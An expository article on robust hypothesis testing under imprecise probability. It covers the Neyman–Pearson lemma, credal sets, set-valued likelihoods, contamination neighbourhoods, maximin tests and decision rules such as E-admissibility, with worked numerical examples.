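# Imprecise probabilities in robust hypothesis testing: tests for sets of distributions and set-valued likelihoods

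## Testing one distribution against another, and what a set of distributions is

Statisticians use a hypothesis test to decide between two hypotheses about where their data came from. In the textbook case each hypothesis is a single probability distribution, and Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the best possible test for that case in 1933. In robust hypothesis testing each hypothesis is a set of distributions, and the aim is a test whose error rates stay under control whichever distribution in the set is the true one. The general theory of such sets is called imprecise probability, and much of its literature is not about tests.

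### The classical test

One of the two accounts is the null hypothesis, which stands unless the data count against it, and the other is the alternative. Suppose an observation x has density f0 under the null and f1 under the alternative (for discrete data, such as counts, these are probabilities). A test specifies the observations for which the statistician rejects the null. She can err by rejecting a true null or by failing to reject a false one. The probability of the first error is the size of the test. Before looking at the data, she sets an upper limit on the size, called the level α, which is very often 0.05. The power is the probability of rejecting the null when the alternative is true, and a good test has high power.

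Enlarging the rejection region raises both size and power, so gaining power this way means accepting a larger size. Neyman and Pearson treated the two errors unequally by looking for the most powerful test among those with size at most α.

When the data are counts, there may be no cutoff that gives a test exactly the desired size. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto (2013) give the example of a Poisson count, the standard model for the number of rare events in a fixed period, with mean 1 under the null and a larger mean under the alternative. Large counts favour the alternative. Rejecting at 3 or more has size 0.080, and rejecting at 4 or more has size 0.019, so no cutoff has size 0.05. A randomised test can reach 0.05 by always rejecting at 4 or more and rejecting with probability about 0.51 at exactly 3. In general, a test is a function φ(x) between 0 and 1, the probability of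 rejecting after seeing x. Its size is the expectation of φ under f0, and its power is the expectation of φ under f1. Hardly anyone would randomise the decision in a real experiment, but randomised tests make the theory much tidier, and they are harder to avoid in robust testing.

The likelihood ratio, f1(x)/f0(x), determines which test is best. It is the density of the data under the alternative divided by their density under the null. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test of size at most α has more power than the test that rejects when this ratio is above a cutoff k, does not reject when it is below k, and, when it equals k, rejects with whatever probability makes the size exactly α. Neyman and Pearson published the lemma in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, in a form quite different from the one on Wikipedia, as the blog post *Neyman and Pearson* (2015)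 points out.

The proof is short. Lecture notes from Louisiana State University, LSU's *Hypothesis Testing IV* (2010), get the whole thing out of one inequality. Write φ* for the likelihood ratio test and φ for any rival of size at most α, and look at the product

(φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (f1(x) − k·f0(x)).

Where f1 is greater than k·f0, φ* equals 1, so neither factor is negative. Where f1 is less than k·f0, φ* equals 0, so neither factor is positive. Either way the product is at least zero, and on ties it is exactly zero. Adding it up over all possible x (integrating, for a continuous observation) therefore also gives something at least zero:

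(power of φ* − power of φ) − k · (size of φ* − size of φ) ≥ 0.

The size of φ* is α and that of φ is at most α, so the second bracket is not negative. The first bracket cannot be negative either, which proves the lemma. Conversely, a test that matches the best power at level α must reject above some cutoff and not below it, except on observations that have probability zero.

Suppose we test at level 0.05 using a single observation x. Under the null, x comes from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Under the alternative, it comes from N(1,1). The likelihood ratio, exp(x − 1/2), increases with x, so it exceeds a cutoff k exactly when x exceeds some number. That number is 1.645, because N(0,1) puts 5 per cent of its probability above it, and the corresponding k is exp(1.145), about 3.14. Under the alternative, x exceeds 1.645 with probability 0.26, since 1.645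 is 0.645 above the mean.

So even the best test misses a true alternative about three times in four, because one observation gives little information when the curves overlap this heavily. The lemma guarantees that no test at this level has higher power. Rejecting when x is above 1.96 or below −1.96 also has size 0.05, but its power is only 0.17, because half of its false rejections come from values below −1.96, which the alternative hardly ever produces.

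A test with a low error rate can also reject the null when the observation strongly favors the null over the alternative. In an example from the Toronto slides, the null mean is 0, the alternative mean is 10 and the observation is 3. The most powerful test at level 0.05 rejects above 1.645, so it rejects the null here, even though the density of the observation is nearly 500 million times higher under the null. Level and power describe how a test behaves over all possible data, not how strongly a single observation supports either hypothesis.

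### Sets of distributions

Every figure in the normal example depends on the two normal distributions being exactly right. Hable's (2008) thesis, *Data-Based Decisions under Complex Uncertainty*, shows why this is an odd assumption. Assuming N(0,1) means assuming that x exceeds 1 with probability 0.1586553…, and nobody has grounds for those digits. Hable suggests that a probability between 0.12 and 0.17 would be more realistic. A great many distributions satisfy those bounds, so adopting the bounds means accepting the whole set of them.

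A set of probability distributions that does the job of a single one is a credal set. The name is the philosopher Isaac Levi's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), and the definition is undemanding: in Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, the only condition is that the set not be empty. Each event A then has a lower probability L(A), the smallest probability that any member gives it, and an upper probability U(A), the largest. (For sets without a smallest or largest member, read "the greatest lower bound" and "the least upper bound".)

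Take a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The credal set contains one distribution for each chance in that range, so L(heads) = 0.4 and U(heads) = 0.6. Tails needs no separate work. In every member the chance of tails is one minus the chance of heads, so the member that makes heads most likely also makes tails least likely. This gives the rule

L(A) = 1 − U(not A),

and here L(tails) = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Because of the rule, a complete list of lower probabilities already contains all the upper ones.

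The two lower probabilities add up to 0.8 rather than 1 because the lowest probability of heads comes from one coin in the set and the lowest probability of tails comes from another. Each coin's own probabilities still add up to 1.

Expectations become intervals in the same way. A bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails has expectation 3p − 1 when the chance of heads is p. Over the set, this ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, so the bet is favourable whichever coin is the real one. A bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expectation between −0.2 and 0.2, so the set does not determine even its sign. The opposite bet has the same interval. Someone who holds both bets is certain to get exactly 0, but the two lower expectations add up to −0.4, because adding them does not account for the fact that the same coin settles both bets.

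Lower and upper probabilities can lose information, because different credal sets can have the same ones. For a single toss, a set of two coins with chances 0.4 and 0.6 of heads has the same lower and upper probabilities as the set of all coins with chances from 0.4 to 0.6. The two sets also give the same lower and upper expectations for every bet on that toss, since the extremes always occur at the ends of the range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* notes more generally that different sets can have the same lower expectations.

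With three outcomes the difference can show up even in a single bet. *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (Walley, 1999) uses the example of a football match. Someone judges that the home side is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. The distributions that satisfy all three judgements form a triangle. One corner is (1/2, 1/2, 0), with the probabilities in the order win, draw, loss. At another, a win has probability 1/2 and the other two results have 1/4 each. At the last corner all three results are equally likely. The probability of a win therefore lies between 1/3 and 1/2, that of a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and that of a loss between 0 and 1/3. The set of all distributions within these bounds is larger than the triangle. It includes (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which the person had ruled out because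 it makes a draw more likely than a win. For a bet that gains 1 on a win, loses 1 on a draw and does nothing on a loss, the lower expectation is 0 over the triangle and −1/6 over the larger set.

This matters for testing because a randomised test, like a bet, attaches a number to each outcome, and the expectation of that number is the probability of rejecting. Walley's bet can be turned into a test that always rejects on a win, rejects half the time on a loss and never rejects on a draw. Its smallest rejection probability is 1/2 over the triangle and 5/12 over the larger set. If these sets were alternative hypotheses, those minimums would be the test's guaranteed power, which differs between the sets even though they give the same probability bounds on every event. Augustin (1999), in *Globally Least Favorable Pairs and Neyman-Pearson Testing under Interval Probability*, warns that reducing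 a set to intervals for events may enlarge it. It is safer to treat the set itself as the hypothesis and the bounds as a summary.

### Where the two lines of work came from

*Minimax Robust Detection* (Fauß, Zoubir and Poor, 2021) traces robust testing to a 1965 paper by the statistician Peter Huber, on a test for data in which a small fraction of the observations may come from any distribution. Huber's sets of distributions are contamination neighbourhoods, which consist of the mixtures (1−ε)P + εH of an assumed distribution P with an arbitrary H. A second line of work, on imprecise probability, began with bets. Bruno de Finetti had treated a person's probability for an event as the one price at which that person would either buy or sell a bet on it. In 1961 C. A. B. Smith questioned whether the buying and selling prices had to be equal, and Peter Walley's 1991 book built a full theory on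 the gap between them. In that theory, a lower probability is the highest price a person will pay for a bet that returns 1 if the event happens. Kurt Weichselberger instead generalised the ordinary axioms of probability so that each event gets an interval, and left the interpretation open. Hable remarks that Walley's and Weichselberger's books look far more different than they are, because Walley writes about gambles and prices and Weichselberger about random variables and expectations. Robust testing and imprecise probability also share mathematics. Quaeghebeur, for example, lists Huber's contamination neighbourhood among the standard credal sets, the sets of distributions used in imprecise probability.

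Robust statistics and imprecise probability theory do not always use sets of distributions for the same purpose. A robust statistician assumes there is one true distribution that she knows only roughly, which Hable calls the sensitivity analyst's point of view. Her set contains distributions close to a model she still more or less trusts. In Walley's theory, a set can also represent a state of belief with no single correct distribution behind it, so the set need not have a true member. Error rates fit the first interpretation better, since a test's size or power is a probability under a particular distribution. As expected, frequentist methods for imprecise probabilities have come almost entirely from robust statistics, according to O'Reilly's textbook section *Frequentist statistics with imprecise probabilities*.

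### Which likelihood?

The proof of the lemma requires a single function f0 and a single function f1. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the alternative is that it is 0.9, and a single toss comes up heads. The numerator of the likelihood ratio is 0.9 and the denominator is anything from 0.4 to 0.6, so the ratio is anything from 1.5 to 2.25. With a cutoff of 2, the verdict depends on which member of the null set the statistician picks.

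When a hypothesis allows many likelihoods, it is not obvious which one the likelihood ratio should use. The Neyman–Pearson lemma does not cover the seemingly cautious choice, the largest likelihood the null allows. That likelihood is 0.6 for heads and 0.6 for tails, which add up to 1.2, so the two numbers are not a distribution. The lemma does apply if we choose one coin from the set in advance, but the test then controls the error rate only for that coin, unless there is something special about it.

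## How a hypothesis comes to have a set of likelihoods

Even ordinary hypotheses can fail to give the data a single likelihood. In *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, Hibshman and Weninger (2021) say that there is no answer to the question of how likely an unfair coin is to give 7 heads in 20 flips. A fair coin gives 7 heads with probability 0.074. For an unfair coin, the probability can be anything from 0, if both sides are heads, to 0.184, if the chance of heads is 0.35. These probabilities form a set-valued likelihood, which is the set of likelihoods the observed data can have under a hypothesis that allows more than one distribution.

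Here the set comes from a vague hypothesis. It can also come from doubts about a model, gaps in a theory or poor records. The origin affects what a statistician can do about the set, because enough data would identify the true member in only some cases.

### Where the imprecision enters

Robust statisticians build the set around a model P. It may be Huber's contamination neighbourhood, in which a share ε of the probability is arbitrary, or a total variation ball, in which no event's probability differs from its value under P by more than a fixed amount. Augustin covers both with one formula. If an event has probability y < 1 under P, its lower probability is (1−ε)y − δ, or 0 where that is negative. Setting δ to 0 gives the contamination neighbourhood, and setting ε to 0 gives the total variation ball of radius δ. *Old Bands, New Tracks* (2015) uses density bands, which bound the density above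 and below at every point. Gül (2026), in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*, measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities, and by related quantities. All these sets have a centre, and the statistician expects the true distribution to be near it.

Some theories don't determine the probability of each outcome even when all their parameters are known. Kaido and Zhang (2019), in *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models*, study models that predict a set of possible outcomes without a rule for which one occurs. For example, a model may predict that only one of two firms will enter a market, but not which one. Suppose a theory implies outcome A in 30 per cent of cases and outcome B in 50 per cent, and permits either in the remaining 20. The probability of A can then be anything from 0.3 to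 0.5, depending on the unknown rule that picks the outcome, which economists call the selection mechanism. Unlike a neighbourhood, this set is not built around a central distribution, and the theory gives no reason to think 0.4 a better guess than 0.5.

An imprecise record can give a hypothesis a set of likelihoods even when the hypothesis is a single distribution. Martin (2023), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework*, observes that every recorded number is really an interval, because measuring devices have limited precision. The likelihood of such a record depends on how it came about. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) shows this with a fair die and a reporter who says only that the result is in {1,2,3,4} or that it is in {3,4,5,6}. In the paper, the reporter picks one of the two sets at random when the result is 3 or 4, so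 the report {1,2,3,4} has probability 1/2. A reporter who preferred that set would give it with probability 2/3, and one who avoided it whenever possible would give it with probability 1/3. If we do not know the reporter's habits, the likelihood of the report under the hypothesis that the die is fair can be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3.

Statisticians usually avoid a set of likelihoods by assuming "coarsening at random", which means that the chance of a given report is the same whichever of the values in it is the true one. There is then a single likelihood, proportional to the probability of the values in the report. This assumption can be impossible, as in the die example. A 1 is always reported as {1,2,3,4} and a 5 is always reported as {3,4,5,6}, so a 3 would always have to be reported as {1,2,3,4} and also always as {3,4,5,6}. Martin thinks the context has to justify the assumption, however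 convenient it is.

When data are recorded as sets that contain unknown exact values, each possible choice of exact values can give a hypothesis a different likelihood. *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes the visible likelihood of the recorded sets from the hidden likelihood of the exact values, which cannot be computed because those values are unknown. An optimistic method chooses the exact values that make the likelihood as large as possible. *Maximum Likelihood with Coarse Data based on Robust Optimisation* is more cautious and uses a maximin criterion, which selects the estimate whose lowest likelihood over the possible exact values is highest. *Learning from Imprecise and Fuzzy Observations* (2013) warns against confusing these sets with sets that are themselves the observation, such as the languages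 a person speaks. A set of languages has no exact value hidden inside it, so it has an ordinary likelihood.

A hypothesis can also get a set of likelihoods from a set of priors. Take a coin with chance θ of heads. Given θ, the likelihood of heads is exactly θ, and the likelihood ratio between any two values of θ is a single number. The hypothesis "θ is between 0.4 and 0.6" has a likelihood only after averaging over θ, which requires a prior distribution, that is, weights on the possible values. If the weights are known only to lie in a set of priors, the average can differ from prior to prior, and over all possible priors on that range it runs from 0.4 to 0.6. A credal set of coins gives the same interval, but here the model of the coin is exact and only the weights are imprecise.

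### When the set is only a nuisance parameter

Textbooks have long dealt with hypotheses that contain many distributions. *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities* (Giang and Shenoy, 2002) gives an example in which a normal observation has mean 0 or 1 and standard deviation 1 or 1.5. If the question is about the mean, the standard deviation is a nuisance parameter, an unknown that affects the likelihood but is not of interest. Under mean 0, an observation of 1.4 has likelihood 0.150 if the standard deviation is 1 and 0.172 if it is 1.5. Under mean 1, the corresponding likelihoods are 0.368 and 0.257.

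Formally, this is the same as a credal set. The unknown contaminating distribution can serve as a nuisance parameter, though a very large one, and so can a selection mechanism. Kaido and Zhang mention earlier work that treats the selection mechanism this way.

For a single observation, the difference is only one of interpretation. A test's error rates depend on which distributions are in the set, not on why they are there. A set of priors over these distributions cannot raise the maximum rejection probability, because the rejection probability under a mixture is an average of the rejection probabilities under its components, and so never exceeds the largest of them. In *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), for example, one test checks whether a sample's distribution belongs to a credal set made up of all the mixtures of some other distributions. The paper points out that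 this is also a test of an ordinary mixture model with unknown mixing proportions.

Whether an unknown parameter stays fixed or can vary within a set matters once observations are repeated. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, θ, lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want the probability of heads and then tails in two tosses. If one coin does both tosses, that probability is θ(1−θ), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25. If each toss may use a different coin from the set, it can be as low as 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 or as high as 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A nuisance parameter normally keeps one value throughout, so the statistician can estimate it more accurately as data accumulate. If contamination changes from one observation to the next, there is no fixed value to estimate. Fauß and colleagues therefore usually prefer methods that adapt to the data where the unknown quantity can be estimated reliably. Where it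 changes too fast, or whole distributions are in doubt, they recommend methods that work acceptably for every member of the set.

### An interval of likelihood ratios

The obvious repair is to keep every likelihood ratio the sets allow. Take an observation with three possible outcomes, a, b and c. The assumed null distribution is P0 = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the assumed alternative is P1 = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), so the ordinary likelihood ratios are 1/6, 1 and 6. Suppose each distribution is subject to 10 per cent contamination. An outcome with assumed probability p has a probability between 0.9p, when the contamination never produces it, and 0.9p + 0.1, when the contamination always produces it. For each outcome, the lowest possible ratio is the smallest alternative probability divided by the largest null probability, and the highest is the largest alternative probability divided by the smallest null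 probability.

| Outcome | Under the null | Under the alternative | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.54 to 0.64 | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| b | 0.27 to 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.37 | 0.73 to 1.37 |
| c | 0.09 to 0.19 | 0.54 to 0.64 | 2.84 to 7.11 |

The table correctly describes the evidence from one observation. Whichever members of the two sets are true, outcome c is at least 2.84 times as probable under the alternative as under the null.

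An interval for the likelihood ratio is much less useful as a test. The interval for b contains 1, so the ratio may favour either hypothesis, and a cutoff of 1 does not determine whether to reject. A cutoff of 3 settles b but leaves c undecided. A cutoff of 2 lies in a gap between the intervals, so only c leads to rejection, whichever pair of distributions is used. Even then, the intervals do not show how often the test will reject a true null.

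Adding the upper likelihoods in the second column can overstate a test's largest probability of rejection under the null. For a test that rejects on b and c, the sum is 0.37 + 0.19 = 0.56, but the true maximum is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46. The sum is too high because it counts the 10 per cent contamination twice, once on b and once on c. The upper likelihoods 0.64, 0.37 and 0.19 add up to 1.20, so no distribution in the null set has all of them. If m outcomes lead to rejection, the sum counts the contamination m times, so the error grows with m and reaches 1 with eleven outcomes.

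Separate bounds for the outcomes do not determine an error rate, and Walley (2002) identifies the general reason. A likelihood ratio uses only the observed data, while frequentist measures average over all the data sets that might have occurred. An error rate is therefore a property of a whole distribution.

With continuous data, the interval is useless for the usual neighbourhoods. The contaminating distribution may put all its probability on the observed point, which makes the upper likelihood there infinite under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio can then be anything from zero to infinity, for every observation. Density bands avoid this because they bound the density itself from above and below.

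*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) gets a similar effect by removing probability. Its example cuts a narrow gap in the density around the observed point for nearly all parameter values. The total variation distance between the old and new models is at most a constant times the width of the gap, yet the likelihood of those parameter values falls to zero. According to *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019), arbitrarily small changes of this kind can move a posterior expectation to any value in the range the prior allows. Error rates are far more stable, because a test's rejection probability cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two models. A gap that removes the likelihood at one point therefore barely affects the size or power of a test fixed beforehand.

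### The best-fitting member or the worst case

A statistician can also pick one ratio from the interval. The usual choice is the generalized likelihood ratio, which divides the largest likelihood under the alternative by the largest under the null. Neyman and Pearson introduced it in 1928, and Lehmann (2006), in *On likelihood ratio tests*, calls it the most common approach to a new testing problem. In the three-outcome example, it gives every outcome, including b, a single number. The ratios are 0.19/0.64, 0.37/0.37 and 0.64/0.19, or about 0.30, 1 and 3.37.

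Those numbers come from different distributions for different outcomes. If c occurs, the null's contamination is on c, and if a occurs, it is on a. Giang and Shenoy prove that likelihoods chosen this way form a possibility function, which gives a set the largest value among its members, whereas a probability gives it their sum. In their normal example, the generalized ratio is 2.14, the likelihood under mean 1 and standard deviation 1 divided by the likelihood under mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. If both standard deviations were 1, the ratio would be 2.46, and if both were 1.5, it would be 1.49.

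The hypothesis that a coin is "not fair" shows the bias this can create. An unfair coin can be as close to fair as we like, so the best-fitting unfair coin never fits worse than the fair one, and the ratio cannot fall below 1. For 7 heads in 20 the ratio is 2.49, which appears to support unfairness, but no result could have made it favor fairness.

Such a ratio can still be a good test statistic, since any function of the data can be one, but its cutoff has to come from a separate calculation of the error rates. Lehmann finds that the generalized ratio leads to the same tests as other principles in many standard problems but performs very poorly in some known examples. *Erich Leo Lehmann* (2012), a survey of his work, reports an alternative that averages the likelihood over the members of each hypothesis. In problems with enough symmetry, the averaged version is more powerful than the generalized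 ratio unless the two coincide. Fauß and colleagues class the generalized ratio with the methods that adapt to the data, and say that guarantees for these often hold only as the sample grows without limit. With contaminated continuous data, the generalized ratio is undefined, because the best-fitting member of each set has a spike at the observed point and the ratio becomes infinity divided by infinity.

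In the worst-case method, the statistician picks two distributions before seeing the data, one from the null set and one from the alternative set, that are as hard as possible to tell apart, and then uses their ordinary likelihood ratio. Both are genuine distributions, so the Neyman–Pearson lemma applies. In the three-outcome example, the hardest pair has ratios of about 0.35, 1 and 2.84, where the first and last are the ends of the outer intervals nearest to 1. The generalized ratio puts the three outcomes in the same order, so for a single observation the two methods give the same tests once each has the right cutoff. The statistician can set the worst-case cutoff using the null distribution in the pair, because no other member of the null set gives a higher rejection probability. For this to work at every level, the same pair must be the hardest at every cutoff, and Fauß and colleagues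 stress that some sets contain no such pair.

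## Error rates and power when each hypothesis is a set

In the classical setting, each hypothesis is a single distribution, so a test has a single size and a single power. Here the null allows a set M0 of distributions and the alternative allows a set M1. A test φ then has a separate rejection probability for each distribution P in either set, written E_P[φ] when P is the true distribution.

The upper size of φ is the largest E_P[φ] over all P in M0, and its guaranteed power is the smallest E_Q[φ] over all Q in M1. A maximin test at level α has an upper size of at most α, and no other test within that limit has higher guaranteed power.

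When each set has one member, the worst-case size, the worst-case power and the maximin test become the size, the power and the most powerful test of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The definition of size changes little, because textbooks already define it as a maximum when the null contains several distributions. The definition of power changes more, because textbooks usually report a separate power for each distribution in the alternative and look for a test that is most powerful against all of them at once. Such a test rarely exists, whereas a maximin test only needs the highest minimum power over the alternative.

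In the three-outcome example, rejecting on c alone has size 0.10 and power 0.60 without contamination. With 10 per cent contamination of each distribution, the upper size is 0.19 and the guaranteed power is 0.54. The classical test at level 0.05 rejects half the time when c occurs, which gives it a power of 0.30 without contamination, but if the null's contamination falls on c, it rejects a true null with probability 0.095. The maximin test keeps the upper size at 0.05 by rejecting 26 per cent of the time (0.05/0.19) when c occurs, and its guaranteed power is 0.14.

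Augustin keeps the randomisation itself precise because a device with known chances can carry it out, so φ(x) is a number, not an interval. Hable shows that testing one imprecise probability against another is the same optimisation problem as finding an ordinary minimax test between their credal sets. The best guaranteed power may be a limit that no ordinary test reaches. Hable therefore uses a slightly more general class of tests, which always contains a best one. Ordinary tests can come as close as we like to the guaranteed power of that best test.

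### When the two sets overlap

Suppose some distribution R belongs to both M0 and M1, and φ has an upper size of at most α. Then

guaranteed power of φ ≤ E_R[φ] ≤ upper size of φ ≤ α.

If a distribution R belongs to both M0 and M1, no level-α test has guaranteed power above α. The guaranteed power is the minimum rejection probability over M1, which cannot exceed the rejection probability under R because R is in M1. The rejection probability under R is at most α because R is also in M0. A test that ignores the data and rejects with probability α therefore has as much guaranteed power as any other level-α test.

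Kaido and Zhang say that such an alternative is not robustly testable. In one of their examples, people work in whichever of two sectors offers them better prospects, and the theory doesn't specify which they choose when the prospects are equal. Some changes in those prospects can produce the same distribution of data as the null allows, depending on how people with equal prospects choose. In their simulations, guaranteed power rises above α only once the change is large enough to separate the null and alternative sets.

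We can use the total variation distance between N(0,1) and N(1,1) to work out where their neighbourhoods begin to overlap. The event whose probability differs most between the two distributions is x > 1/2, which has probability 0.309 under the null and 0.691 under the alternative, so the distance is 0.383.

The total variation distance between the two normal distributions is 0.383. If the balls of radius ε around them in this distance share a distribution, that distribution is within ε of each normal, so the normals are at most 2ε apart. The balls are therefore disjoint for ε below 0.191, half of 0.383. They meet at that radius because the equal mixture of the two normals is 0.191 from each.

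If two contamination neighbourhoods share a distribution, its density at every point must be at least (1−ε) times the larger of the null and alternative densities there. The larger density integrates to 1 + 0.383 and the shared density to 1, so overlap requires (1−ε) × 1.383 ≤ 1. The neighbourhoods are therefore disjoint for ε below 0.383/1.383, or about 0.277. This threshold is higher than the 0.191 for total variation balls because a contamination neighbourhood is only part of the total variation ball with the same ε. A contaminated distribution keeps a fraction 1−ε of the assumed density everywhere, whereas a member of the ball can remove all the probability from some region.

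The 27 per cent contamination threshold is high because the two normals are a full standard deviation apart. For N(0,1) against N(0.1,1), the thresholds fall to 0.020 for total variation balls and 0.038 for contamination neighbourhoods. If 4 per cent of the data may come from anywhere, no test is guaranteed to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation. Collecting more data does not help, because a distribution that belongs to both sets could be the source of every observation. In the classical problem, a test can detect any shift given a large enough sample.

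### Sets that differ but have a mixture in common

Two sets of distributions with no common member can still be impossible to test against each other. Suppose the null is a fair coin, the alternative is a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and we see one toss. Choosing one of the two unfair coins at random gives heads with probability 0.5, just like the fair coin. A test's size is therefore the average of its powers against the two unfair coins, so the smaller power cannot exceed the size.

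Here a second toss of the same coin does help. The two tosses agree with probability 0.52 for either unfair coin and 0.50 for the fair one, so a test that rejects when they agree has guaranteed power of 0.52, slightly above its size of 0.50. In *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, Kania, Manole and colleagues (2026) study larger problems in which the alternatives surround the null set. They note that the standard robust method, a likelihood ratio test between the closest members of the two sets, does not apply to such problems.

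The difficulty with a single observation disappears if each set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Contamination neighbourhoods and total variation balls are convex.

### The smallest sum of errors

If M0 and M1 are convex, a test's upper size plus its largest probability of missing a true alternative (1 minus its guaranteed power) is at least 1 − D, and some test attains this bound. Here D is the total variation distance between the closest members of M0 and M1, or the infimum of the distances if no pair is closest. According to *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026), Charles Kraft published this result in 1955 and credited it to Lucien Le Cam.

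One half of the proof uses the fact that, for any P in M0 and Q in M1, E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ] is at most the total variation distance between P and Q. Guaranteed power therefore exceeds upper size by at most D, so at level α it is at most α + D.

The other half uses the minimax theorem to show that a test can reach this bound. The argument uses a game in which a statistician chooses φ, an opponent chooses P from M0 and Q from M1, and the statistician wins E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ]. If the opponent moves first, the statistician can reject wherever Q has the higher density and win exactly the distance between P and Q. The opponent's best choice is then the closest pair, and the statistician wins D. If the statistician moves first, the opponent replies with the null member that makes her size largest and the alternative member that makes her power smallest, so she wins her guaranteed power minus her upper size.

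Moving first is never an advantage in this game. By the minimax theorem, it is not a disadvantage either if the payoff is linear in each player's choice, both players choose from convex sets, and one of those sets is compact (roughly, it contains the limits of its members). Under these conditions, guaranteed power minus upper size can be as large as D.

In the three-outcome example, the closest members of the two sets are (0.54, 0.27, 0.19) and (0.19, 0.27, 0.54), which are 0.35 apart in total variation. Rejecting only on outcome c has worst-case errors of 0.19 and 0.46. They add up to 0.65, which is 1 − 0.35, the smallest sum any test can have.

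Kraft's version requires every distribution in both sets to have a density with respect to one common measure. Many sets in robust statistics fail this condition. A total variation ball, for example, contains distributions that put a small share of their probability on a single point, which can be anywhere. Larsson and colleagues repeat an example in which the formula then fails. Under the null, the observation is a fixed but unknown number between 0 and 1, and under the alternative it is uniform on that interval. Any finite mixture of null distributions puts all its probability on finitely many points, which have probability zero under the uniform distribution, so D is 1 and the formula implies a perfect test. But a test of upper size α rejects with probability at most α at every point, and hence on average over the interval, so its power is at most α.

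Larsson and colleagues prove a version of the formula for any two sets, after enlarging them with limits that are not always ordinary probability distributions. They also show that the original formula holds without a common measure if the sets are convex and weakly compact. In one of their examples, the observation lies between 0 and 1, and its mean is at most, say, 0.3 under the null and at least 0.6 under the alternative. The best test rejects with probability equal to the observation. Its overall rejection probability is the mean, so its upper size is 0.3 and its guaranteed power is 0.6. Rejecting whenever the observation is at least 0.5 has upper size 0.6, because a null distribution can put probability 0.6 on 0.5 and the rest on 0. The guaranteed power is only 0.2, because an alternative can put nearly 0.8 of its probability just below 0.5 and the rest on 1.

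Kraft and Le Cam's sum gives both errors equal weight, while a Neyman–Pearson test limits one of them. Hable connects the two approaches by showing that, for any α, there are weights for which a test with upper size exactly α is maximin if and only if it minimises the weighted sum of the two worst-case errors.

### What failing to reject means

A rejection counts against every member of the null set, because the test rejects with probability at most α under each one. Failing to reject does not likewise support every member, because the data may be compatible with only one extreme member, or the test may have little power.

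Kania and colleagues give an example from particle physics. Physicists check collision data against the predictions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, but they have to approximate those predictions with simulators. If they reject the simulated distribution, the reason may be that the simulator is slightly wrong. They can rule out that explanation by testing a whole neighbourhood of the simulated distribution, but a failure to reject is then compatible with new physics whose effect is no bigger than the error they allowed for.

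The guaranteed power indicates how strongly a failure to reject counts against the alternatives. If it is 0.95, the test fails to reject with probability at most 0.05 under any alternative in the set, so failing to reject is real evidence against all of them. The maximin test in the three-outcome example has guaranteed power 0.14, so it can miss a true alternative 86 per cent of the time.

### Other ways to choose

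When each hypothesis is a set of distributions, a test has an interval of probabilities for each type of error. In the three-outcome example, the test that rejects only on c has a false rejection probability between 0.09 and 0.19 and a miss probability between 0.36 and 0.46. The maximin criterion uses only the upper ends of these intervals. A statistician could also put limits on the lower ends, or rank tests by a weighted average of the two ends.

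Decision theorists have compared several rules for choosing when probabilities are imprecise. Isaac Levi's E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the credal set. Peter Walley's maximality discards an option only if one other option is better under every distribution in the set. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues distinguish these rules from maximin with a small example that can be read as a choice of verdict. The probability that the alternative hypothesis is true lies between 0.25 and 0.75. A correct verdict is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and suspending judgement 0.4 whichever hypothesis is true.

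The maximin choice is to suspend judgement, because either verdict could have an expected value as low as 0.25. E-admissibility allows either verdict but not suspension, because under every distribution at least one verdict has an expected value of at least 0.5. Maximality allows all three options, because neither verdict is better than suspension under every distribution.

The disagreement between E-admissibility and maximality disappears if the statistician can toss a coin to choose the verdict. The toss is worth 0.5 under every distribution and suspension only 0.4, so maximality also rules out suspension. Schervish and colleagues confirm a theorem of Walley's that the two rules agree whenever the options include all their mixtures and the credal set is closed and convex. Tests satisfy the condition on options because they can be randomised. Maximin would choose the coin toss. If suspension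 were worth 0.6, maximin would choose it, and the other two rules would allow it alongside both verdicts.

These rules can also leave the decision open after the data are observed. Suppose the two hypotheses are equally probable and the loss from a false rejection is three times the loss from a miss. Rejecting is then the better choice when the likelihood ratio exceeds 3. For outcome c, the ratio lies between 2.84 and 7.11, so E-admissibility and maximality permit either rejecting or not rejecting. A statistician who rejects only when every pair of distributions supports it would suspend judgement on c and would not reject for any outcome. The worst-case rule uses 2.84, so it does not reject.

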